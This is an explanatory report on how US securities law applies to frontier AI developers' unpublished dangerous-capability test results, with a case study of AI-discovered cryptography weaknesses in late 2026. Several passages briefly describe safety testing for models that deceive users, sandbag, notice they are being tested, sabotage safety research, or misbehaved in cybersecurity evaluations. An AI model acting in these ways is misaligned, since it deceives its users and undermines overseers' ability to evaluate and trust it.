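# Material nonpublic information and whistleblowing about dangerous AI capabilities

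## Listed AI developers, their internal safety tests and the securities rules

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for dangerous abilities and do not publish everything they find. Once such a company's shares trade on an exchange, an unpublished finding may be material nonpublic information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and nonpublic if investors in general do not have it yet. US federal securities law restricts who may trade on such information or pass it on. It also protects some workers who report wrongdoing, and a few of them can earn money by reporting it.

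Suppose an engineer at a listed developer (a frontier AI company with publicly traded shares) reads on an internal page that next month's model gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen, and that the filter meant to stop this often fails. Nobody outside the company knows. She could sell her shares in the company, call a government testing institute or talk to a reporter. If she thinks the company has misled its investors about the filter, she could also write to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law. Selling might be a crime, while writing to the SEC might bring her legal protection and even an award. The legal status of calling the institute or talking to a reporter is less clear, and a lot depends on whether she speaks for the company, what she has promised to keep secret and whether she gets anything in return.

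### What developers test for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its testing in some detail. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four dangers. Individuals or small groups with little money might use a model to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Better-funded groups might use one to create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Models might automate research and development, above all in AI, and speed up progress beyond what anyone can manage. A model with wide access inside an organization might sabotage that organization's work, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

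Anthropic also tests for cyberattacks, which are not on that list. Its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated in July 2026, describes a second framework, written to comply with California's AI transparency law and other rules. This framework adds cyber offense, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover many of the same risks.

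Some test results show how far a model gets on set tasks, or how much it helps a person who is trying to do something dangerous. In February Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge and could carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard, but was far from able to automate research fully. Other results concern behavior: whether the model deceives its users, pursues goals nobody gave it, notices that it is being tested, or might be hiding an ability by performing badly on purpose. A last group concerns the safeguards around the model. Testers look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the filters, and the company checks its defenses against theft of the model.

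Much of this reaches the public as a judgment in words. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Small changes in wording can convey important information. By the time of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. In the same card it kept its rating for automated AI research at low, which was consistent with outside testing by the evaluation group METR. An employee who had known about the first change a week early would have known something about the company that shareholders did not, whether or not it would have mattered to them.

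### Who sees the results, and when the public does

The staff who run internal safety tests are not the only people who know the results. Anthropic has also worked with outside testers, including METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its risk reports go to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's shares for sale, describes a structure in which the trust elects a majority of the board.

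The company publishes two main kinds of document. It releases a system card with each new model family, describing the family's abilities, known limitations and safety evaluation results. It also releases a risk report every three to six months that covers its activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use.

That schedule leaves gaps in disclosure. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models, so staff had experience with it before any customer did. A finding made just after one risk report may also go unpublished for months until the next, unless it appears sooner in a system card or a separate announcement.

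Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It cut text that it expected would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave the full report to an internal team whose job is to challenge it and to its technical employees more broadly, and planned to show it to some external reviewers. All of these reviewers were to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a sensible check on the company's secrecy, but it also means that a large number of people, many of them probably shareholders, can read safety findings that the investing public cannot.

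Employees who are worried by what they read can raise concerns internally. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety policy.

### Which frontier developers are listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, under the symbol ANT. The offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company had already warned buyers in its prospectus that its most capable models could give meaningful help to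 people seeking dangerous weapons.

*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), a wire story carried by ABC News, called Anthropic the first major AI lab to reach an IPO, which is right if one counts only companies whose main business is AI models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, earlier in the year (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*). Its shares started trading on Nasdaq on June 12, five months before Anthropic's IPO. The other listed developers have been public for much longer: Microsoft since 1986, Amazon since 1997, Google (now part of Alphabet) since 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, since 2012.

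OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for an IPO in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The most recent report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), puts the offering in the first half of that year.

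### Four separate questions

Companies do not have to disclose every important finding, and the law does not protect everyone who reports a danger. Securities law treats the following as separate questions, with different rules and partly different enforcers.

| Question | Main rules | Who enforces them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the test result material? | The Supreme Court's "reasonable investor" test | Courts, in cases brought by the SEC, the Justice Department or investors |
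| Must the company publish it? | Reporting duties under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934; the ban on misleading statements in SEC Rule 10b-5 | The SEC; the Justice Department for willful violations; investors who sue over misleading statements |
| Who may trade or talk? | Rule 10b-5 for people who trade or tip; Regulation FD for the company's selective disclosures | The SEC and the Justice Department, sometimes investors; for Regulation FD, the SEC alone |
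| Who is protected for reporting it? | Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002; the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Workers themselves, through the Labor Department or the courts; the SEC in some cases |

Even if the engineer's finding is material, her company may still be free to keep quiet about it, because US law imposes no general duty to disclose every material fact. The company must avoid half-truths, which are statements that are literally true but mislead because of what they leave out. The engineer may not sell her shares before the finding is public, even if the company's silence is lawful. She also may not tip a friend, which means passing on the information so that the friend can trade, in breach of a duty and for some personal benefit.

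An engineer's protection under securities whistleblower law for reporting the finding depends chiefly on whether she reasonably believes that someone is defrauding investors or breaking the SEC's rules. She can be protected even if she honestly and reasonably misread the company's disclosures. If she is right that a model is dangerous but has no such belief, these statutes may not protect her, because a danger to the public is not enough by itself.

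### The SEC, the Justice Department and private plaintiffs

The SEC brings civil cases. It can seek fines, make wrongdoers give up their profits and bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies, but it cannot send anyone to prison. It also writes many of the rules, reviews companies' filings and runs the whistleblower award program.

The Justice Department brings criminal cases. Its prosecutors must show that the defendant acted willfully and prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the SEC has to meet. An individual convicted under the 1934 Act faces up to 20 years in prison. The two agencies often pursue the same insider trading case at the same time.

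Private plaintiffs are mostly shareholders who say they overpaid because the company misled them. They usually sue as a class after bad news pushes the price down. Under Rule 10b-5 they have to show, among other things, that the company made the misleading statement knowingly or recklessly. Buyers in a recent IPO can sue more easily, because the Securities Act of 1933 doesn't require them to prove intent if the registration statement contained a material misstatement. Anthropic, which listed only weeks ago, faces this risk now, and an old safety finding that contradicts its prospectus could become evidence.

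### What listing changes

Once a company lists, it must file annual and interim reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify. It must also report certain events within four business days. Its directors and senior officers must disclose their own trades in its shares. None of these forms has a specific entry for test results, but the company describes its risks in each filing and could do so misleadingly.

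Listing also makes a company subject to Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"). A private company can tell only a favored investor that a safety test went badly. If executives of a public company share material nonpublic information with market professionals, or with shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must also disclose it to the public. It must do so at the same time if the executives shared the information intentionally, and promptly if they shared it by accident.

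For employees, the largest change is protection under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. It bars public companies from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for reporting suspected fraud on investors, whether to a supervisor or to the government. The protection extends to subsidiaries whose results the parent includes in its consolidated accounts, so xAI staff probably gained it when SpaceX listed, even though xAI itself never sold shares to the public.

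Many of the securities rules already applied to AI developers before they listed. The ban on securities fraud covers private shares as well as listed ones. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving investors about what its technology could do, which is a fair analogy for an AI company that overstates its safeguards. SEC whistleblower awards are also available in cases against private companies, and pay 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, because its separation agreements made departing employees give up their right to an award.

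Securities rules already apply in part to OpenAI. The company is trying to raise up to $20 billion from investors, and it must not defraud them in what it says about its safety tests. An engineer who suspects fraud can take the evidence to the SEC and may earn an award. Dodd-Frank protects her from retaliation if she reports to the SEC first. If she tells only her manager, she generally cannot rely on section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act until OpenAI becomes a public company.

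## When a test result is material

Whether the engineer who read about the failing pathogen filter may sell her shares depends first on whether the finding is material. The leading cases on materiality concern takeovers, a cold remedy and an ore discovery in Ontario. They apply to a frontier model only by analogy, and some of the analogies are better than others.

### The reasonable investor

The definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five of its own people on TSC's board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC. An appeals court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider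 it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too easy to meet and instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway did not have to show that anyone would have voted differently.

Twelve years later, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this standard to Rule 10b-5, and so to decisions about buying and selling securities. The Court also repeated another wording from the *TSC* opinion, now quoted more often by lawyers, under which an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought that it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The justices did not want fear of liability to lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information.

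The test remains the law. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* reported that John White, a former head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, called it objective and company-specific at a meeting in March 2024. Because the test is company-specific, a finding that would delay the next Claude model might be important to someone buying Anthropic shares, while the same finding about an Amazon model could easily be insignificant next to Amazon's warehouses and cloud business.

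### One drill core in Ontario

Worrying test results mostly concern events that may never happen. For such events, courts use a formula from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. According to the SEC Historical Society, the decision was the leading rule on insider trading for the next decade. It is probably the closest precedent for a secret test result.

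Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, had been exploring eastern Canada since 1957. Its staff surveyed more than 15,000 square miles from the air, looking for rock that conducted electricity unusually. They started drilling at one such place, near Timmins, Ontario, on November 8, 1963, and stopped four days later at 655 feet. The chief geologist judged by eye that 599 feet of the core averaged 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc. A chemical assay in early December roughly confirmed his estimate and also found silver. Five experts, including the company's own geophysicist, later testified for the company's side, and none had seen or heard of a first hole like it in a search for such metals.

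The company did not yet own all the land around the hole. Its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other officers and directors, and the team hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren core elsewhere. Drilling then stopped until March 31, 1964 while the company bought land. During those months, several people who knew the secret result, and others they had allegedly tipped, increased their combined holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and from no call options to 12,300. A call option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the price rises.

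By April 10 further drilling had turned up more ore. New York newspapers reported a rich strike on April 11, and the next day the company said in a press release that the reports were exaggerated and the drilling so far was inconclusive. On April 16 it announced at least 25 million tons of ore. The shares closed that day at $36.38, up from $17.38 on the day drilling began. A month later they sold for $58.25.

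The trial judge ruled that the drilling results did not become material until April 9. Expert witnesses for the defense agreed that one core does not prove an ore body, let alone a mine, and the judge considered the first hole too "remote" to have moved the market. His ruling cleared almost everyone who had bought during the winter.

The Second Circuit reversed. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable the event looks, balanced against how large it would be "in light of the totality of the company activity". The chance of a mine was more than marginal, and the mine would be enormous. Four insiders had spent more than $100,000 on the company's shares and calls, and some of the buyers had never before owned a call or even a Texas Gulf share. These purchases showed what the insiders thought about the drill hole, whereas the trial judge had listened to experts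 on what they should have thought about one drill hole. The court called the purchases "the only truly objective evidence" that the core mattered.

Nobody disputed that the company had a good reason for secrecy. That reason excused its silence, but the insiders still could not trade until the news was public. The court was also willing to punish insiders who were merely careless, but that part of the ruling no longer holds because the Supreme Court has since required a guilty state of mind in every Rule 10b-5 case.

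A striking test result resembles the Texas Gulf drill core in several ways. It is early and incomplete, few people know about it, the company has respectable reasons to keep it quiet, and the people best able to judge it often own shares. The analogy is weaker on valuation and trading. An investor in 1963 could use the market price of copper to put a rough value on a mine, but there is no comparable price for a model's skill in virology. Texas Gulf's insiders also bought shares, which people seldom do without expecting a gain, while an AI company's employees are more likely to sell, perhaps to pay taxes, buy a house or reduce a large holding in one stock. The Second Circuit allowed for such trades, noting that regular or sporadic trading by an informed person might be very weak evidence of materiality. Sales under a plan made months earlier would be poor evidence that a finding was material,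 but if five members of one testing team sold all their shares in the week after a bad result, a jury could infer that the result was material.

### Merger talks and other uncertain events

The Supreme Court adopted the formula in *Basic*. Basic Incorporated had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares, although it had been talking to a buyer since 1976. Shareholders who sold before the merger was announced missed the higher price. The company argued that talks cannot be material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and told courts to look at the facts of each case. They should judge the probability of a merger from signs of serious interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions or instructions to bankers, and its magnitude from the size of the companies and the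 premium shareholders could expect.

At an AI developer, a test result that is only recorded in a spreadsheet would give a court little evidence about the chance of a delay. That chance would look higher if the chief executive called a meeting about the result or the board discussed moving the release date.

The company in *Basic* also defended its proposed line by arguing that premature news misleads investors, because most early talks fail. The justices answered by quoting another court, which had said that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". So a developer can't easily argue that a preliminary safety finding is immaterial because the public would overreact to it. A need for secrecy doesn't make a finding immaterial either. A test result may describe a method that terrorists could copy, which is an excellent reason to withhold it, but that reason bears on whether the company has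 a duty to publish.

A false denial does not make a trivial fact material. If a company wrongly says its model failed a test that no investor cares about, the error alone does not violate Rule 10b-5.

*Basic* dealt only with mergers, and the justices expressly declined to address other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. But they took their formula from a case about drilling results, so it presumably applies to laboratory results too.

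### Small samples and the 5% rule of thumb

Safety tests often involve small numbers. One tester may find one prompt that gets past a filter, or a trial may compare a dozen people who used a model with a dozen who did not. A developer might argue that no result is material until it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

Matrixx Initiatives argued that reports of harm from its product were not material unless they were statistically significant, and it lost. The company got about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy, and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Brecher's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* puts the number of reports at between 12 and 23, against millions of products sold. WilmerHale, a law firm, says in *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* that Matrixx publicly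 denied any link and raised its forecast for sales growth. When a television program reported a study linking Zicam to loss of smell, the shares fell about a quarter in one day, from $13.40 to $9.94. A trial court dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had not alleged a statistically significant link. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed.

The Supreme Court's reasoning applies well to AI. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* quotes the Court's point that doctors and drug regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so in some cases reasonable investors would too. AI developers likewise add filters or restrict a model without waiting for a large trial. For adverse reports to be material, the justices required "something more" than their bare existence, which could come from the reports' source, content or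 context. One anonymous user's story about a jailbreak would probably fall short, but it would be much harder to dismiss a report from a biologist on the company's own testing team who got the same harmful answer ten times.

By an old rule of thumb in accounting, an error of less than 5% in a company's financial statements is not material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), using the example of a company that has overstated its net income by 4%, accepts 5% as a first step but not as the whole analysis. A smaller error may be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with regulations or raises managers' bonuses.

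In practice, managers do not always treat errors above 5% of earnings as material either. For *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson read companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot. This is better evidence of how managers judge their own mistakes than of what the law requires.

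The bulletin has limited authority on test results. It gives the staff's views on financial statements, and a footnote excludes the question of whether something might be material to investors for non-financial reasons. A test result is not an entry in the accounts, so the 5% figure applies to it only by analogy.

The SEC staff thought that a company's past price swings may offer some guidance on whether information is material, but quoted accounting standard-setters who had called the expected market reaction "too blunt an instrument to be depended on". Anthropic's first weeks on the Nasdaq support that view. The shares fell by more than 10% on their second day amid a wider sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). On December 3, after the cryptography results of November, they reached a record $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares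 Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). When the shares move that much on ordinary trading days, an observer would struggle to isolate the effect of one safety finding.

### A 10% chance of a delayed release

A numerical example shows how probability and magnitude combine. Everything in it is invented except Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fortune reported from the company's securities filing.

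Suppose an internal test shows that a filter on the next model often fails, and that this creates a 10% chance of delaying the release by a quarter. Suppose also that the model would bring in extra revenue equal to 20% of a normal quarter, or $3.4 billion, and that a delay would wipe out this sum. The expected loss is then

0.10 × 0.20 × $17 billion = $340 million,

which is 2% of one quarter's revenue. The table varies both assumptions.

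| Chance of delay (invented) | 5% of revenue at stake ($0.85 billion) | 20% at stake ($3.4 billion) | 60% at stake ($10.2 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $17 million | $68 million | $204 million |
| 10% | $85 million | $340 million | $1.02 billion |
| 50% | $425 million | $1.7 billion | $5.1 billion |

Few investors would care about an expected loss of $17 million at a company this size, but almost all would want to know about an even chance of losing more than half a quarter's revenue. The middle case could go either way on these figures alone, and a court wouldn't decide it by multiplying the probability of the loss by its size.

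Revenue in one quarter is also a poor measure of magnitude for a company whose price depends on growth. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and $340 million is roughly 0.02% of that, which looks trivial. But suppose investors believed that a late release would let a competitor take customers permanently, cutting Anthropic's value by 5%, or $75 billion. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $7.5 billion, more than twenty times the first estimate. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about a one-in-ten chance of losing 5%. Whether a test result is material can therefore depend on why a delay would hurt the company, even when everyone agrees on the delay's probability and length.

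Whether a test result is material also depends on what investors already expect. If one release in twelve is delayed by three months, investors should already allow for about an 8% chance of such a delay, and news that this release has a 10% chance adds almost nothing. If the chief executive has just publicly promised a date, the same news adds more.

### How a test result reaches the share price

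A delay is only one of the ways in which a safety finding can change what a company is worth.

| Route | Example of a test result | What investors would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed release | A filter on the next model often fails | How much revenue depends on the model, and how long a fix would take |
| Liability | Testers find a flaw that later contributes to an injury | The likely size of claims, and whether the finding proves that the company knew |
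| Regulation | A model causes an incident that the company must report | Whether officials could fine the company or restrict the model |
| Lost customers | A model deceives users or tampers with their work | How many customers rely on it for sensitive tasks |
| Valuable ability | A model finds software flaws better than experts do | Whether the company can sell the ability safely |

A bad test result usually affects a company's finances most directly by delaying a release, but it can cost money even without a delay. In February Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under stricter protections than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. These included real-time filters, manual vetting of users who wanted an exemption, and controls against theft of the model. A finding that moves a model under the stricter protections adds costs and may put off some customers.

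A test result can also affect a company's value through liability, though more slowly. The result harms nobody by itself, but after an accident it may show that the company knew of the danger. A reasonable investor would have to consider both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court holds the developer liable.

Regulation has become a more plausible reason for a test result to be material since California and the European Union began to regulate frontier models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the rules on incident reporting, model evaluation and risk management. California's law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. A breach might be material even if the fines are small, much as a small accounting error may be material when it affects compliance.

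Findings about a model's behavior matter most to customers who give it a lot of freedom. Anthropic expected major governments and large technology companies, including other AI developers, to use Opus 4.6. If tests showed that a model quietly sabotaged work, those customers would have the most to lose, and some of them spend heavily.

Finally, a dangerous capability can also make a model more valuable to customers. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers can find flaws in a client's own software, and the client may pay well for that. The same finding can therefore delay the model's release and increase its sales. It may be material even if nobody can predict which effect will be larger, because an investor would want to know about both.

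### Hard cases

A preliminary result can be material. In *Texas Gulf*, the geologist's estimate by eye counted, although an assay would have been more accurate, because the core far exceeded anything the experts knew. First runs of AI tests are often wrong because of simple errors, such as a bug in the scoring program. If half of all alarms disappear when the team repeats the test, the chance of a delay is halved, but it may still be high enough to make the first result material. The Second Circuit also separated basic facts from interpretation and did not expect insiders to share their educated guesses with the market. A log showing that the current model completed a forbidden task is a fact, while a tester's hunch that the next model will be dangerous is closer to a guess.

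Null results, where testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it, are rarely material. Anthropic has already published low ratings for most of the risks it tracks, and another test that agrees with them doesn't change the total mix of information. Similarly, Texas Gulf's insiders could buy shares at little financial risk partly because the public had no idea that a mine was likely, so finding no ore would hardly have lowered the price. A null result becomes material when investors expect the opposite. If a company's valuation assumed that its next model would automate most of its research, a test showing that the model could not do so would be serious news. A clean result that ends a well-known delay would be too.

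Suppose instead that the company has decided never to release the model. The result then can't be material because of lost sales, since no sales were expected. But staff may still use the model, and it might damage the company's systems, or a thief might copy it. The result may also be the best available evidence about the next model, which the company does intend to sell. A worrying finding about a small research model that was built to study deception and then deleted would probably not be material for any of these reasons.

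A company's private test result adds little if it only confirms a jailbreak that outside testers have already published. It can add much more if the public has seen only a general warning, such as the statement in Anthropic's prospectus that a model may help someone who seeks dangerous weapons. A test showing that a particular model does give such help, and that the filter fails to stop it, greatly changes the estimated probability of harm. Partial leaks may not make the result public either. In *Texas Gulf*, rumors had circulated for days, but insiders who traded just before the official announcement were still held liable.

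### Are dangerous-capability results generally material?

Someone who wants employees and companies to treat all such results with care could argue as follows.

1. The value of a frontier developer depends mainly on its ability to keep releasing more capable models.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities affect whether it can release them, when, and with what restrictions.
3. A bad result therefore raises the chance of a loss that is large for the company, even if the chance remains small.
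4. Reasonable investors act on incomplete evidence, as experts and regulators do.
5. Many dangerous abilities are also valuable, so a high score is news about future sales as well.
6. Results of tests for dangerous abilities are therefore generally material.

The first premise is true of Anthropic and much less true of Amazon or Microsoft. It also mattered in the Zicam case, where one product made up most of the company's sales. The second premise depends on the company's conduct. A developer can change a safety policy it wrote itself, and if it releases its models on schedule whatever the tests show, the results do not predict delays, though they may still predict lawsuits. The fourth premise holds in some cases, and the Supreme Court went no further than that about reports of adverse drug reactions.

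Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. Developers run many tests, and most presumably come out about as expected. Such results hardly change the total mix, and treating them all as material would produce the flood of trivia that the justices feared in *TSC*. The argument does support the narrower claim that, at a company that earns its money from its models, a result is probably material if it would change a release decision or greatly surprise people who follow the company closely. WJLTA's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, a post on a law journal's blog, argues that the doctrine is broad enough to reach the material risks of frontier AI companies. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which risks are material.

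### Danger to the public and importance to investors

A deeper objection is that the argument counts harm to other people rather than harm to the company. The reasonable investor is deciding whether to buy, sell or vote a company's shares, and harm to other people matters to that decision only if it also harms the company through one of the routes above. Anthropic assesses both the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the risk if the whole industry behaved as it does. A shareholder needs an estimate of what Anthropic itself stands to lose, which neither assessment provides.

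The test fits catastrophes especially badly because it measures magnitude by shareholders' losses, which cannot exceed the value of their shares. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that makes Anthropic worthless. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the expected loss to shareholders is $1.5 billion. That figure is the same if the accident also kills a million people, or everyone. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made fun of this before Anthropic listed, with invented risk factors that warned buyers about the collapse of civilization in the same tone as a weak credit rating.

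One reply is that the loss of the whole company is important enough on its own. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court approved the reasoning of an earlier judge who compared a small company's merger to its death. Information about an event that important can be material at an early stage, even though most mergers at that stage fail. By the same reasoning, a fairly small chance of corporate ruin could be material, whether or not the rest of the world is ruined too. It is unclear how small that chance could be. One in a thousand may well be too remote, and investors have already read many warnings about AI.

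Fear of a dangerous model would probably also hurt the company before any catastrophe did. If a test showed that a model could help start a pandemic, officials might restrict it within weeks and large customers might leave. Even an investor who thinks human extinction is absurd could want to know that a legislator who disagrees is about to see the evidence. This argument holds only if someone outside the company learns of the finding and acts on it.

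Another reply concerns diversified investors. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would suffer if one of them caused a disaster, even if that company never paid for the damage. But the fund could not protect its other holdings by selling its Anthropic shares. The reply is stronger when investors are voting, as they were in *TSC*, because a fund might reasonably want to replace directors who endanger the rest of its portfolio. At Anthropic, however, ordinary shareholders do not choose most of the board.

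These replies narrow the gap between danger to the public and importance to investors but do not close it. The gap is widest when harm would be serious and hard to trace. For example, a test might show that a model gives untrained people modest help with poisons. If police could rarely link a poisoning to a chatbot conversation, the company would face few lawsuits and might lose few customers. The result might then be immaterial, even though public health officials would want it urgently.

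Some reformers would leave that gap in place. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that companies report AI's consequences for their operations, customers or financial results instead of abstract measures of capability. They favor this language because courts, legislators and investors already understand it. A company could follow their proposal without ever mentioning the poison test.

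## The cryptography results of November 2026

In late November 2026, news came out that unreleased models at Anthropic, a listed company, had found new weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The company's shares went up. This is probably the closest thing so far to a real test of whether findings of dangerous abilities are material, but it is a messy one because there were two separate findings, a false rumor, and an announcement about something else on the same day.

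| Date | Event | Public at the time? | Anthropic shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October, by one second-hand account | Anthropic finds weaknesses in cryptography now in use | No | Not yet listed |
| November 16 | Anthropic sends drafts of other papers, on new quantum-resistant encryption, to outside cryptographers and the US government | No | Not yet listed |
| November 19 | Trading begins | Yes | Offered at $83 |
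| Week of November 23 | A sell-off in AI stocks reaches its low for Anthropic | Yes | Fall to the $70s |
| November 28–29 | Rumors spread that an AI company has broken common encryption | Yes, but largely wrong | No trading |
| November 30, daytime | Anthropic announces a training delay; Reuters reports a coming announcement on encryption | Yes | Open about 7% up, reach $107 |
| November 30, evening | Anthropic publishes the papers | Yes | No trading |
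| December 2–3 | US agencies warn of discoveries by AI companies | In part | Record $123.18 on December 3 |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the unpublished weaknesses | In part | No trading |

### The published attack

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve some of them. The US government has therefore chosen "post-quantum" standards that should withstand such a computer. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

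The papers of November 30 describe a quantum algorithm that in theory solves the problem behind both standards faster than any earlier method. It has no practical effect for now. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, on the versions people actually use, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves much too slow to matter. A new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, calculated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quoted an MIT cryptographer as saying the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

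Experts changed their minds a little. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, but still counted them among the strongest available. The review group thought it reasonable to expect better versions of the attack and left open whether any would become practical. Three other papers that Anthropic published the same evening strengthened confidence in a slower alternative.

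The outside cryptographers and officials who received the drafts on November 16 had two weeks' notice, and Anthropic was a listed company for most of that time. Outside review is normal in this field, but whether it is legal under Regulation FD depends on who receives the drafts and on what terms.

### The unpublished weaknesses

The other finding concerns encryption in use today. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, working independently and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on today. Both companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding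 their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The dates matter because Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares on November 19. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), a short summary of a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, says that Anthropic made its discovery in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. It also identifies the affected method as elliptic curve cryptography, though neither company has named it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that private conversations between the government and the AI companies began in the summer. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, by his account, but believed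 they plausibly could with enough computing power. If either account is right, Anthropic knew something important about its models before its shares began trading, even if it did not yet have the final result.

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The request came before the rumors began to circulate online.

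On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had privately told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The NSA did not specify which systems were affected, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, though Anthropic and seven other technology companies supported the government's call to switch quickly to post-quantum standards.

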